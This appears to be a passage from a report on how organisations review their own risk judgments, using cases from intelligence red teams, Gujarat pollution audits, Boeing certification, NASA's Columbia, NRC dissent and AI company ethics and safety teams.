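Different models found different errors in Litvak's test, whereas running the same model three times found no additional ones. All 11 systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, a large improvement on 71. They all missed the other seven, although if their misses had been independent, the chance of all 11 missing any given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. In all seven cases, Litvak had deleted something from the paper, such as a statement that the researchers had reported everything they measured. The models were much better at noticing wrong sentences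 than missing ones. Checklists are good for finding omissions, so a lab could use several models to look for mistakes in a risk report and have a person check it against a list of required contents.

Reviewers will probably use AI whether or not a lab wants them to. At ICML 2026, Kim, Deng and colleagues randomly assigned some papers and reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a policy that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text. The choice of policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions, and about 27% of papers were accepted under each. But in an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted using one in a way it prohibited. If a lab wants reviewers to write down their own findings before consulting a model, it would do better to collect them before handing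 out the model's report than to rely on a rule.

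## Have intelligence red teams caught what other analysts missed?

Intelligence agencies can't test their analysts with planted errors, as a journal can test its reviewers, but events occasionally show who was right. Agencies have spent fifty years trying to organise disagreement among their analysts, and Israel's army has kept a unit for this purpose since the 1970s. The unit's chief reportedly warned that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, shortly before the attack of 7 October 2023 that killed more than 1,200 people.

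### The failure of 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Israeli military intelligence had watched their armies gather, but its analysts held to what Israelis now call the "conception", the belief that Egypt wouldn't go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria wouldn't go to war without Egypt. So they took the Egyptian build-up for an exercise. The CIA made much the same mistake. Documents excerpted in Marchio (2023), *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, show that CIA analysts wrote in the agency's bulletin on the day of the attack that neither side seemed bent on starting a war.

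At least one Israeli officer recognised that the exercise was cover for an attack. Binyamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in the army's Southern Command, argued this in two papers in the first days of October, but his superior didn't pass them on.

By the night of 7 October 1973, Israeli ministers were asking why nobody had called up the reserves in time (Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974*). That November, the cabinet told the Agranat Commission (1974) to examine what Israel had known about the enemy's intentions and how officials had assessed it. The commission found that political leaders had received only one assessment, from military intelligence, and called for several competing ones. A former deputy foreign minister, writing in The Jerusalem Post, traces military intelligence's devil's advocate unit, nicknamed Ipcha Mistabra (Aramaic for roughly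 "the opposite stands to reason"), to the commission's report.

The commission put most of the blame on army officers and little on ministers. Oren (2022), in *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, notes that Israelis still argue about this division of blame, and that the prevailing account came from a commission formed by the government in office during the failure. If ministers shared the blame, a unit inside military intelligence could fix only part of the problem.

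### What the unit warned of

One of the unit's best-known successes comes from Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah, when a missile hit a naval vessel off Lebanon and killed four people. The ship's anti-missile system was off because naval intelligence denied that Hezbollah had such a weapon. The devil's advocate had pointed to reports that it did, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's advocacy and cyber security*, but the system stayed off.

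The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* summarises a television report on four warnings the unit's chief gave between 21 and 27 September 2023, ten to sixteen days before Hamas's 7 October attack. He sent two notes to decision-makers in the army and the government, and made the same case at two intelligence meetings. Most officials thought Hamas wanted quiet, but he argued that it would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering.

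This account relies on a letter that the officer wrote in December 2023, and people tend to remember their warnings as clearer than they were. But many officials received the notes, so an inquiry can check them. He seems to have judged Hamas's intentions correctly. As reported, though, his warning included no date, place or method, and "a confrontation" could have meant another week of rocket fire. Even a commander who believed the warning would not have known to expect thousands of fighters to cross the fence.

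### Seeing the danger and acting on it

Other people in Israeli intelligence did know the method. They had a Hamas plan, later called "Jericho Wall", to launch a surprise attack on the army division around Gaza and take hostages. DW reports that Yahya Sinwar, who became head of Hamas in Gaza in 2017, was its main author. In July 2022 a senior general ordered preparations for a war based on the plan, but according to Ynet nobody acted.

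Shortly before the attack, a sergeant in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, emailed senior officers that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me", in an exchange quoted by the Institute for Defense Analyses. Soldiers watching the border also reported warning signs. In September 2026 the army dismissed the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, who had allegedly disregarded their reports and called detailed warnings "completely imaginary" (Swan, 2026, *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures*).

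In all these cases somebody saw part of the danger and others didn't act on it. But Israeli intelligence also failed to understand evidence it already had. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes how officers noticed the signs and explained them away. According to The Jerusalem Post, Israeli intelligence admitted that too few of its officers understood how committed Islamists think, though many had excellent technical training. Roni Numa, the general investigating how the army handled Jericho Wall, was shocked to learn that some units had thought speech-to-text software could replace Arabic specialists (Israel National News, *October 7th massacre*, 2026).

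The official inquiries found both kinds of failure. The army's own findings of February 2025 included a lack of critical internal review, according to the Center for Israel Education (2025), even though the army had a unit for that purpose. The unit had shrunk to a handful of staff (The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*). In November 2025 a panel under another former general, Sami Turgeman, finished reviewing 25 internal inquiries. It concluded that information the army already held "could and should have led to an alert" (quoted in JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*). The panel listed inadequate understanding of the threat and failure to engage with Jericho Wall as separate causes.

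These findings are incomplete. The panel thought some of the 25 inquiries were inadequate, and said nobody had examined how the army handled intelligence in the years before the attack (i24NEWS's *IDF review panel systemic and long-standing failures caused Oct 7 catastrophe*). Numa's investigation is meant to fill part of that gap. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues that explanations centred on analysts and organisations neglect the role of political leaders. On 25 November 2026 parliament voted 65 to 50, in a preliminary reading, for a bill to create a state commission with broad powers, but the bill must pass three more votes (Al-Monitor's *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* (2026)).

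What an organisation should spend money on depends largely on whether it fails to see dangers or fails to listen to warnings. If three independent reviewers each find 40% of flaws, together they find 78%. If managers act on 30% of correct warnings, the organisation fixes about 24% of its flaws. Doubling the number of reviewers raises this to 29%, while doubling the share of warnings that managers act on raises it to 47%.

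### Why official dissent is easy to discount

A devil's advocate has to argue against the prevailing view, and so would have warned that Hamas was about to attack whether or not it was. The warning is therefore weak evidence, even to an open-minded listener.

Suppose a commander puts the chance of an attack at 2%. If the advocate warns in 80% of cases when an attack is coming and 60% when it isn't, a warning should raise the commander's estimate only to 2.6%. An ordinary analyst who warns in 40% of cases when an attack is coming and 2% when it isn't misses more attacks, but a warning from that analyst should raise the estimate to 29%. The unit's chief apparently meant what he wrote in September 2023, but his readers may have had trouble telling that he did.

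American officials saw this difficulty when they considered copying the idea. After the 1973 war, William Colby, the CIA's director, asked his staff for a way to challenge the consensus automatically, and they interviewed senior intelligence managers about it. According to Marchio, some managers objected that role-playing pushes an advocate towards extreme positions. One asked what policymakers should do with a contrary view that the agency had no reason to think correct. An earlier suggestion was to print the advocate's case in an annex labelled as artificial, which would have encouraged readers to discount it.

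The staff's 1974 study also observed that the versions most acceptable to managers were the least likely to have a real impact. The final proposal was to appoint an advocate only for papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or very harmful if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on it.

The choice of reviewer also matters. Richard Shryock, who led the CIA staff's reviews of past failures, wanted somebody who didn't have the professionals' preconceptions, "at least not the same ones". Israel's unit seems to have fallen short of this. The former minister writes that most natural candidates are former senior intelligence officials who often share the leadership's outlook. The unit's small staff also relied mainly on summaries written by the analysts they were supposed to challenge, so they could miss whatever those analysts had left out. The former minister is arguing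 for a new national body and has a reason to stress the old unit's faults, but a reviewer who sees only the summary has the same problem in any organisation. An AI lab's red team should be able to read the test transcripts as well as the draft risk report.

### Team B and dissenters chosen for their beliefs

In 1976 the American government tried using outsiders who sincerely disagreed with its analysts. A board of presidential advisers had asked for a rival analysis of Soviet strategic weapons, and George H. W. Bush, Colby's successor at the CIA, agreed. He and a committee of the board picked three "B Teams" to compete with the agencies' analysts. The teams on missile accuracy and air defence worked constructively and without publicity. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined the much broader question of Soviet objectives. Marchio calls its report a "lengthy polemic"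 against the official analysts. Someone leaked the report soon afterwards.

The organisers had chosen Pipes's team for its beliefs, and the team said openly in its report that its members took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. They had some grounds for this view, because official estimates in the 1960s had underestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would build. The team also fairly criticised analysts for assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did.

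But the team's own estimates were poor. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the actual number was less than half that. The team also found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway. A CIA review in 1989 found that official estimates from 1974 to 1986 had also exaggerated how fast Soviet forces would modernise. So the organisers had recruited dissenters who leaned towards the mistake the official analysts were already making.

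They could not have known that in 1976, which is another reason to recruit from both sides. Anyone could guess the team's conclusion from the list of members, so the report carried little information about the Soviet Union. A lab that appoints three prominent AI pessimists, or three prominent sceptics, to challenge its release decisions would get equally predictable reports.

Choosing people by belief may not have been the only problem. The team on missile accuracy got on better with its opponents, perhaps because its subject was narrower and more technical than a government's intentions. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who developed methods for analysts, remembered the exercise as "entrenched warfare between long-term adversaries". In 2005 the Robb-Silberman commission, which examined American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, still recommended contrarian groups "licensed to be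 troublesome", but said they should not simply take a harder line, as Team B had.

### What everyone assumed about Iraq

American and British intelligence judged in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles. The Robb-Silberman commission called the American agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons, and thought analysts had been too attached to their assumptions about Saddam Hussein's intentions.

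Some analysts did dissent, but only in part. The CIA believed that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were better suited to rockets, and they were right. But the department agreed, on other grounds, that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the nuclear case but accepted that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Each dissenter doubted the part they knew best and accepted the rest. So several people can each find a real flaw without anyone questioning the overall conclusion.

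In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 inquiry described how secrecy hindered the people best placed to object. Specialists in the Defence Intelligence Staff thought a government dossier was too certain that Iraq was making chemical weapons. Their managers told them that another report settled the matter, but secrecy rules kept the specialists from reading it. MI6, the foreign intelligence service that had supplied the report, withdrew it in 2003 as unreliable. Butler's committee also thought that British analysts had leaned towards the worst case partly because they had underestimated Iraq's nuclear work before 1991. This fits the forecasting researchers' observation that analysts overreact to their last mistake.

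The CIA set up a Red Cell, a small group for unconventional thinking, within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. But the Senate's intelligence committee concluded in 2004 that the agencies had believed in Iraqi weapons so strongly that they hadn't used their red teams or devil's advocates to test the belief. Two Red Cell papers that Marchio cites from March 2003, the month of the invasion, were about Saddam Hussein going into exile. If a red team examines a belief only after somebody doubts it, it will tend to skip the beliefs that everyone shares.

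### Trials of structured methods

After the intelligence failure over Iraq, American officials put much of their trust in structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures for questioning a conclusion. A 2007 directive required analysts to use them as far as possible. In one well-known technique, Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst lists every plausible explanation, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and tries to reject explanations rather than find support for a favourite.

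Here is how it might have looked for the Syrian build-up in early October 1973.

| Evidence | Syria plans to attack | Syria fears an attack | Syria is holding an exercise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syrian forces gather near the front | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| A Syrian officer calls the build-up defensive | Fits if he is misinformed or lying | Fits | Fits poorly |
| The Soviet Union flies its advisers' families home | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly |

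The first row is the most alarming, but it fits every explanation, so it doesn't help analysts choose between them. The other two rows are evidence against an exercise but can't separate the remaining explanations. The method can show analysts that they have less evidence than they thought, but someone still has to decide what "fits" means, and an analyst who holds the conception will fill in the table accordingly.

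Controlled tests of analysis of competing hypotheses have been discouraging. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a problem with a known statistical answer. The trained analysts didn't follow all its steps. Evidence that it reduced confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate.

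Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami reported related results in 2018, apparently from the same analysts, so the two papers don't independently confirm each other. Analysts who used the method were better at telling which information was useful, but those who didn't use it gave slightly more accurate probabilities. The researchers adjusted each person's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across people. This cut the average error by 61%, a far larger effect on accuracy than the method had.

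Martha Whitesmith (2019) tested the version of the method that Britain's Cabinet Office taught to analysts. Compared with a control group, it didn't reduce confirmation bias or the tendency to give information too much or too little weight because of the order it arrived in. A 2008 experiment by Paul Lehner and colleagues found that the method reduced confirmation bias, but only among people with no professional experience of analysis, and the experiment had just 24 participants.

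All these experiments were small and used artificial problems, and an hour's exercise may not capture what a team gains from spending weeks on a matrix that colleagues can inspect. They also tested only one technique, so they aren't evidence against red teams. But most of the endorsements of structured techniques came before these tests. Officials recommended the techniques after two terrible failures because they sounded as if they would prevent more, and the later tests give a lab no good reason to require the one they examined. A lab would probably do better to collect separate probabilities from its reviewers and average them, while still reading any objection that only one reviewer raises.

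### What the case record leaves out

Inquiries follow disasters, but when a warning works, the attack may never come and nobody appoints a commission to find out why. In the spring of 1973, Israel's army mobilised part of its forces because some leaders feared an Egyptian attack. None came, and the intelligence chief, who had said there would be no war, gained credibility that gave his views more weight in October. The alert may have wasted money or persuaded Egypt to wait.

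Warnings that came to nothing leave even less of a public record. Israel's devil's advocate unit was right in 2006 and apparently in 2023, but there is no published count of its other warnings, or of the dangers it missed along with everyone else. Two successes in ten warnings would be impressive, but if the unit wrote two hundred in those years, a commander had good reason to ignore any one of them.

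The unit's defenders think it succeeds if it makes the main analysts compete over interpretations and state their assumptions more clearly, whether or not it is right. Three authors with experience of the unit take this view in a 2023 history of it, which Kobi Michael reviews in INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*. They also found that the unit worked better when the head of military intelligence trusted its chief. Improving the main analysts' work is a reasonable aim, since a good challenge can improve even a correct assessment. But if nobody scores the unit, it can decline for years without anyone noticing. Marchio likewise calls the CIA's Red Cell a success without saying how many errors it caught.

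Knowing about past failures doesn't seem to stop people from repeating them either. Israeli media covered the 1973 intelligence failure heavily as its fiftieth anniversary approached. Two weeks before the Hamas attack, the commander of Unit 8200 warned the unit in a letter that the same error could happen again, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024). The sergeant whose warning sounded "imaginary" worked in that unit.

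## How much do independence and authority matter once reviewers are chosen?

The Israeli sergeant who warned that Hamas's plan was no longer only on paper had the skill to see the danger but no power to make anyone act. Good reviewers also need independence and authority. They are independent if the people whose work they judge can't reward or punish them, and they have authority if something has to happen when they object.

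### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. An audit firm cannot work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who file false reports can lose their licence. Even so, factories paid about $480 on average for an audit that typically cost about $800 to do properly, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

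*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed this system for a random half of 473 plants over two years. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, so auditors gained nothing from a reputation for leniency, and paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter received $700.

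Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants that had hired their own auditors.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants under the new rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

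"Just below" means 75% to 100% of the legal limit for suspended particles, a kind of air pollution. Auditors the plants hired reported only 7% of particle readings as over the limit, while in the back-checks, 59% were over. The new rules greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it, since auditors still reported far more readings just below the limit than the colleges found.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from choosing more honest auditors. This is the clearest evidence so far that the conditions of review can matter as much as the choice of reviewer. Independence can persuade reviewers to report a flaw they have seen but doesn't help them find one, so a lab should expect a smaller gain than Gujarat,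 where the old system was corrupt and auditors mostly failed to report what they could easily have measured.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Reported pollution at those plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although something else might have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could keep a higher fee and still invent their readings, and plants could still look for a lenient auditor if assignment weren't random. A lab that copied only the central payment shouldn't expect the same result.

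The plants also polluted less once the reports became more honest. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, though a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that, and the fall shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator was much more likely to act on extreme violations. It threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

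A back-check also works only if someone can obtain the right answer cheaply. A lab could pay an outside team to rerun a random fifth of its virology tests and compare the scores, but it has no comparable way to check a verdict on whether a model has crossed the CB-2 threshold.

### Employees who certify their own company's aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to check every part of every new aircraft, so it authorises some of Boeing's own employees to do this on its behalf. More than 1,000 of them approve designs, witness tests and inspect production. Like safety reviewers in an AI lab, they work for the company that wants the approval.

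After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an expert review of this arrangement. The panel held over 250 interviews and published its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. By then Boeing had moved these employees into a separate reporting structure, which the panel thought had reduced the opportunities for interference. But managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide whom the company furloughs first.

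An engineer's company supervisor influenced the engineer's pay and career, and also took part in the yearly audit of the engineer's work on the FAA's behalf. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Managers could end up investigating safety complaints from their own reporting chain. Many employees doubted that Boeing's anonymous reporting system protected their identity, and preferred to take concerns to their manager. The panel couldn't verify that anyone systematically recorded and resolved those concerns.

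The executives above them had only a weak financial reason to welcome bad news, because product safety made up about 4% of the annual bonus award in 2022. Interviewees also described cases in which FAA managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled the certifying employees and the FAA's oversight team without consulting either group.

The panel relied on interviews and documents, and Congress hadn't asked it to investigate particular accidents. Its report is therefore good evidence of how a company can leave reviewers exposed after a reorganisation, but it can't show how many flaws those reviewers missed as a result. The FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations in September 2024.

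### What Columbia's engineers lacked

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Some NASA engineers were worried and asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but shuttle managers didn't pursue them. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights, and they had returned safely. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

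The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had come to accept foam strikes without enough engineering justification, and that the safety staff whose job was to object had stayed silent. The shuttle programme paid for much of their work. Their replacements would have faced the same pressures, and the board warned in a chapter called *History As Cause* that NASA's problems "cannot be solved simply by retirements, resignations, or transferring personnel".

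The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters. Stephen Turcotte, a board member, told the journalist Warwick, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." According to the text Spaceflight Now published, only this authority could waive technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch.

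Under this arrangement, somebody with no launch schedule to protect would have decided whether a foam strike was a problem. That might not have saved Columbia, because an independent engineer could also have believed that foam was harmless. The worried engineers mainly needed the power to order photographs. A lab could give its reviewers a similar power to demand another week of testing without letting each of them veto a release, so that false alarms would do much less harm.

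Later assessments cover the authority's design more than its results. *Organizational Structure*, part of a NASA follow-up to the board's report, found that safety and engineering organisations across the agency lacked authority and independence. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) lists NASA's separation of technical authority from programme authority among other organisations' best practices. Neither shows that the new authority caught dangers the old system would have missed.

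The shuttle's later record is too short to settle the question. NASA lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights and none in the 22 that followed. If the risk on each flight had stayed the same, the chance of no loss in those 22 flights would still have been about two in three.

### A formal right to dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees nuclear power plants, gives its staff a right to object but not a veto. An employee who disagrees with a document still in draft can file a non-concurrence. Once the agency has settled its position, the employee can file a differing professional opinion. A panel examines the opinion, a senior manager decides and gives reasons, and the employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official. Employees can file these opinions anonymously and ask the agency to publish the result.

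Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rarely file formal dissents, which the agency calls differing professional opinions. It makes hundreds if not thousands of decisions a year, but NRC (2014) counted only 28 of these dissents since 2004. The agency had decided 24 of them, but the report did not say how many had changed anything. Seven of the nine users of the process who answered a survey thought it had added value to the final decision, though that doesn't mean it changed the decision.

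Objectors are sometimes right. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* describes an employee who argued that the NRC had cited a Nebraska plant for breaking requirements that didn't exist. The panel agreed, so dissent can correct excessive caution as well as neglect. The same group's *NRC's Decision Making* describes a case in which a panel accepted that staff hadn't asked all the relevant safety questions before letting a plant operate for 21 days with a broken emergency generator. Its subtitle, "18 Reasons Why You Are Right, but Wrong", suggests that the objector won the technical argument but lost the decision. The group campaigns on nuclear safety and presumably picks cases that make the regulator look bad, so we can't use these two cases to estimate how often objectors succeed.

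Harrison reports that NRC managers would keep both procedures even if neither ever changed a decision, because they value giving staff a formal way to be heard. That is a reasonable aim for an employer, but a lab that wants dissent to catch flaws should also count how often an objection changes a decision and how often later evidence supports the objector.

Users gave very different accounts of what happened to them afterwards.

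| What users reported | Differing professional opinion (9 replies) | Non-concurrence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managers heard their views | 9 of 9 | not reported |
| Managers fully considered their views | 7 of 9 | 32% |
| They received an award | 6 of 9 | not reported |
| They received poor performance reviews afterwards | not reported | 75% |
| Colleagues or managers excluded them from work activities | not reported | 63% |
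| Managers passed them over for promotion | not reported | 25% |

The second column comes from the NRC's 2014 account and the third from Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). The nine were among only 12 users still at the agency, so the survey would have missed anyone who had left because of retaliation. The two procedures may also provoke different reactions, because a non-concurrence holds up a document on its way through management, while a differing professional opinion goes to a panel after the work is finished.

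Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, obtained survey figures that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had blacked out. Every user of the agency's differing professional opinion procedure who replied in 2016 reported a negative consequence, but he acknowledges that this could have been a single person. The internal study of reprisals, released in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), warned against generalising from such small surveys. Employees' ratings provide somewhat firmer evidence. The NRC's inspector general confirmed in 2010 that several employees had received lower ratings straight after a non-concurrence, but couldn't establish that the objection was the reason.

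Fear can silence people whether or not managers retaliate. In the NRC's 2015 survey, about 62% of employees were willing to use the procedures for formal objections, 15% were not, mostly because they expected negative consequences, and the rest were unsure. If only one specialist in the agency notices a flaw, the chance that no formal objection will follow is therefore between 15% and 38%. The share of staff who thought it safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015. But the NRC Office of the Inspector General noted in 2000 that reviews in 1987, 1989 and 1994 had all found fear of reprisal, so a written policy evidently doesn't remove it quickly.

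The speed of handling objections matters too. The NRC used to aim to finish a differing professional opinion in 135 business days, and sometimes took longer. A lab would have released the model long before then. In March 2026 the agency cut the target to between 11 and 21 days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff who handle a case now work on nothing else until they finish it, and the agency uses a screening tool to give more resources to objections that appear more important for safety. A lab could easily have its staff work on one case at a time. Screening is riskier because somebody has to judge how serious an objection is before anyone has examined it properly. Columbia's managers, for example, would have given a foam strike a low score.

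### The price of separation

One good argument against separate safety offices is that reviewers learn much of what they know by working beside the people whose designs they judge. A reviewer in another building may hear about a problem too late or not understand it.

Boeing's experience supports them. The FAA panel found that engineers with certifying duties outside Washington state felt isolated and had little organised mentoring. In some parts of the company, they couldn't openly exchange information with designers during the design phase. The panel thought this might be hampering the engineering. Some employees avoided discussing whether a design met the rules, and if a discussion became heated, others could see it as interference. The panel praised an earlier period when specialists in human factors (how people use and misuse equipment) worked closely with pilots and engineers in Seattle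 on the 757 and 767. The specialists' influence declined after Boeing reorganised, decentralised and cut staff.

Separation can also reduce reviewers' skill. Experienced certifying engineers had retired or left during the pandemic, and the panel feared that those who remained had too little time to train others. An independent office without enough experts will depend on the people it is supposed to check, as Israel's devil's advocate unit did. Frequent rotation has a similar effect. Duflo and colleagues suggest leaving auditors in place for more than a year when they need a long time to learn a client's business, as financial auditors do. AI reviewers probably need a long time too, because they have to learn how a lab trains and tests its models.

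Whether separating reviewers from designers helps overall depends on how many flaws reviewers notice and what share of those they report. Suppose an engineer who works beside the designers notices 60% of flaws but reports only half of those, because the designers' manager sets the engineer's pay. The lab then learns of 30% of the flaws. If a reviewer in a separate office notices 35% and reports nearly all of them, the lab learns of slightly more, about 33%.

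But a lab can separate reviewers' pay from the product team without moving their desks. If the first engineer stays beside the designers, has their pay set by somebody outside the product team, and reports 90% of the flaws they notice, the lab learns of 54% of its flaws. Friendship with the designers could lower the reporting rate, as it may on ethics boards, but the lab still learns of more flaws than it would with the separate office as long as the engineer reports more than about 55% of those they notice. Some AI labs are now attempting this combination with embedded assessors, who have employee-like access but are employed by another organisation. Some of Boeing's engineers had the reverse, with limited access to the designers and a supervisor who could still affect their pay.

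## What has happened to safety and ethics reviewers inside AI companies?

Technology companies have appointed people to question their AI plans since at least 2018. Several of the best-known groups broke up within a few years, mostly because their companies could ignore or dismiss them. The leading labs now give some outside reviewers much more access, but at Anthropic and OpenAI the chief executive still plays a large part in the final decision.

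### Four groups that broke up

In March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on AI, and cancelled it nine days later. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. The council was to meet only four times that year and had no power over products, so it might have achieved little anyway. But it collapsed over the choice of members. Google had wanted a range of political views, while staff found James's views harmful and saw no clear reason to include her. A company that recruits people who disagree should be able to say which risks each would help it notice.

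Google's Ethical AI team studied the harms of technology that Google was building. One of its leaders, Timnit Gebru, left in December 2020 after managers asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google staff from it. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and did not meet the company's standard for publication. Two months later Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company. Even if Dean was right about the gaps in the paper, the team lacked independence, because the company it criticised decided what it could publish and who kept their job.

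Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a more successful ethics board for a while. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 most of the board voted against even a small trial of drones carrying Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Texas, Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop such drones for schools. Nine of the board's 11 members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The chief executive said he had meant to start a discussion. Resigning had more effect than voting, though a board can't do it repeatedly. The board had recognised the problem and told Axon, but it had no authority to stop the company from going ahead.

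OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other teams. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team never received the promised share. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do.

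Superalignment was a research team rather than a review panel, but it also failed because it lacked the authority to make the company keep its promise. Selection doesn't seem to have been the problem, since the members cared a great deal about AI risk and Sutskever had co-founded the company. Sharing OpenAI's mission didn't protect them when they needed something other teams also wanted.

These four cases are famous because they ended badly. A reviewer who persuades a manager to fix a problem rarely makes the news, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often reviewers fail.

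### What ethics staff say about the work

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with people whose job was to bring ethics into product development at technology companies. It found that company policies, everyday practice and results were only weakly connected. A company could publish principles and hire people to apply them without changing its products much.

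The interviewees described three obstacles. Their colleagues' work revolved around launches, which ethics questions tend to delay. Companies rewarded teams for improving metrics, and ethical improvements are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on, so they had to start persuading people again. As a result, staff took a personal risk whenever they raised a problem, and the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds.

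Reorganisation could do as much damage as retaliation, though it gets less attention. A reviewer with no formal power depends on knowing which engineers will listen, and loses that knowledge whenever the company moves people around, even if nobody intends to weaken the reviewer. Ali and colleagues didn't measure how many problems went unfixed, and product managers would probably describe some of the same disputes differently. Safety reviewers at AI labs may also have an easier time than these interviewees, because labs have written policies that require somebody to assess certain risks.

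*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the task into five questions: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and what resources it has. The paper compares the options without recommending a single design. Google's council ran into trouble over its membership, Axon's board could not bind the company, and Superalignment lacked resources.

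A binding vote is of little use to a board that sees only what the company chooses to show it. Granting a binding vote also gives the company more reason to appoint people who will agree with it, so who chooses the members matters more as the board gains power.

### Who decides at the three leading labs

The labs' safety frameworks give different people the final say. The OpenAI column describes the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, and the Google DeepMind column describes the February 2025 version of the Frontier Safety Framework.

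| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who advises | Staff experts, other employees and outside reviewers | Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff | Safety researchers and internal councils |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a person the chief executive names | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council |
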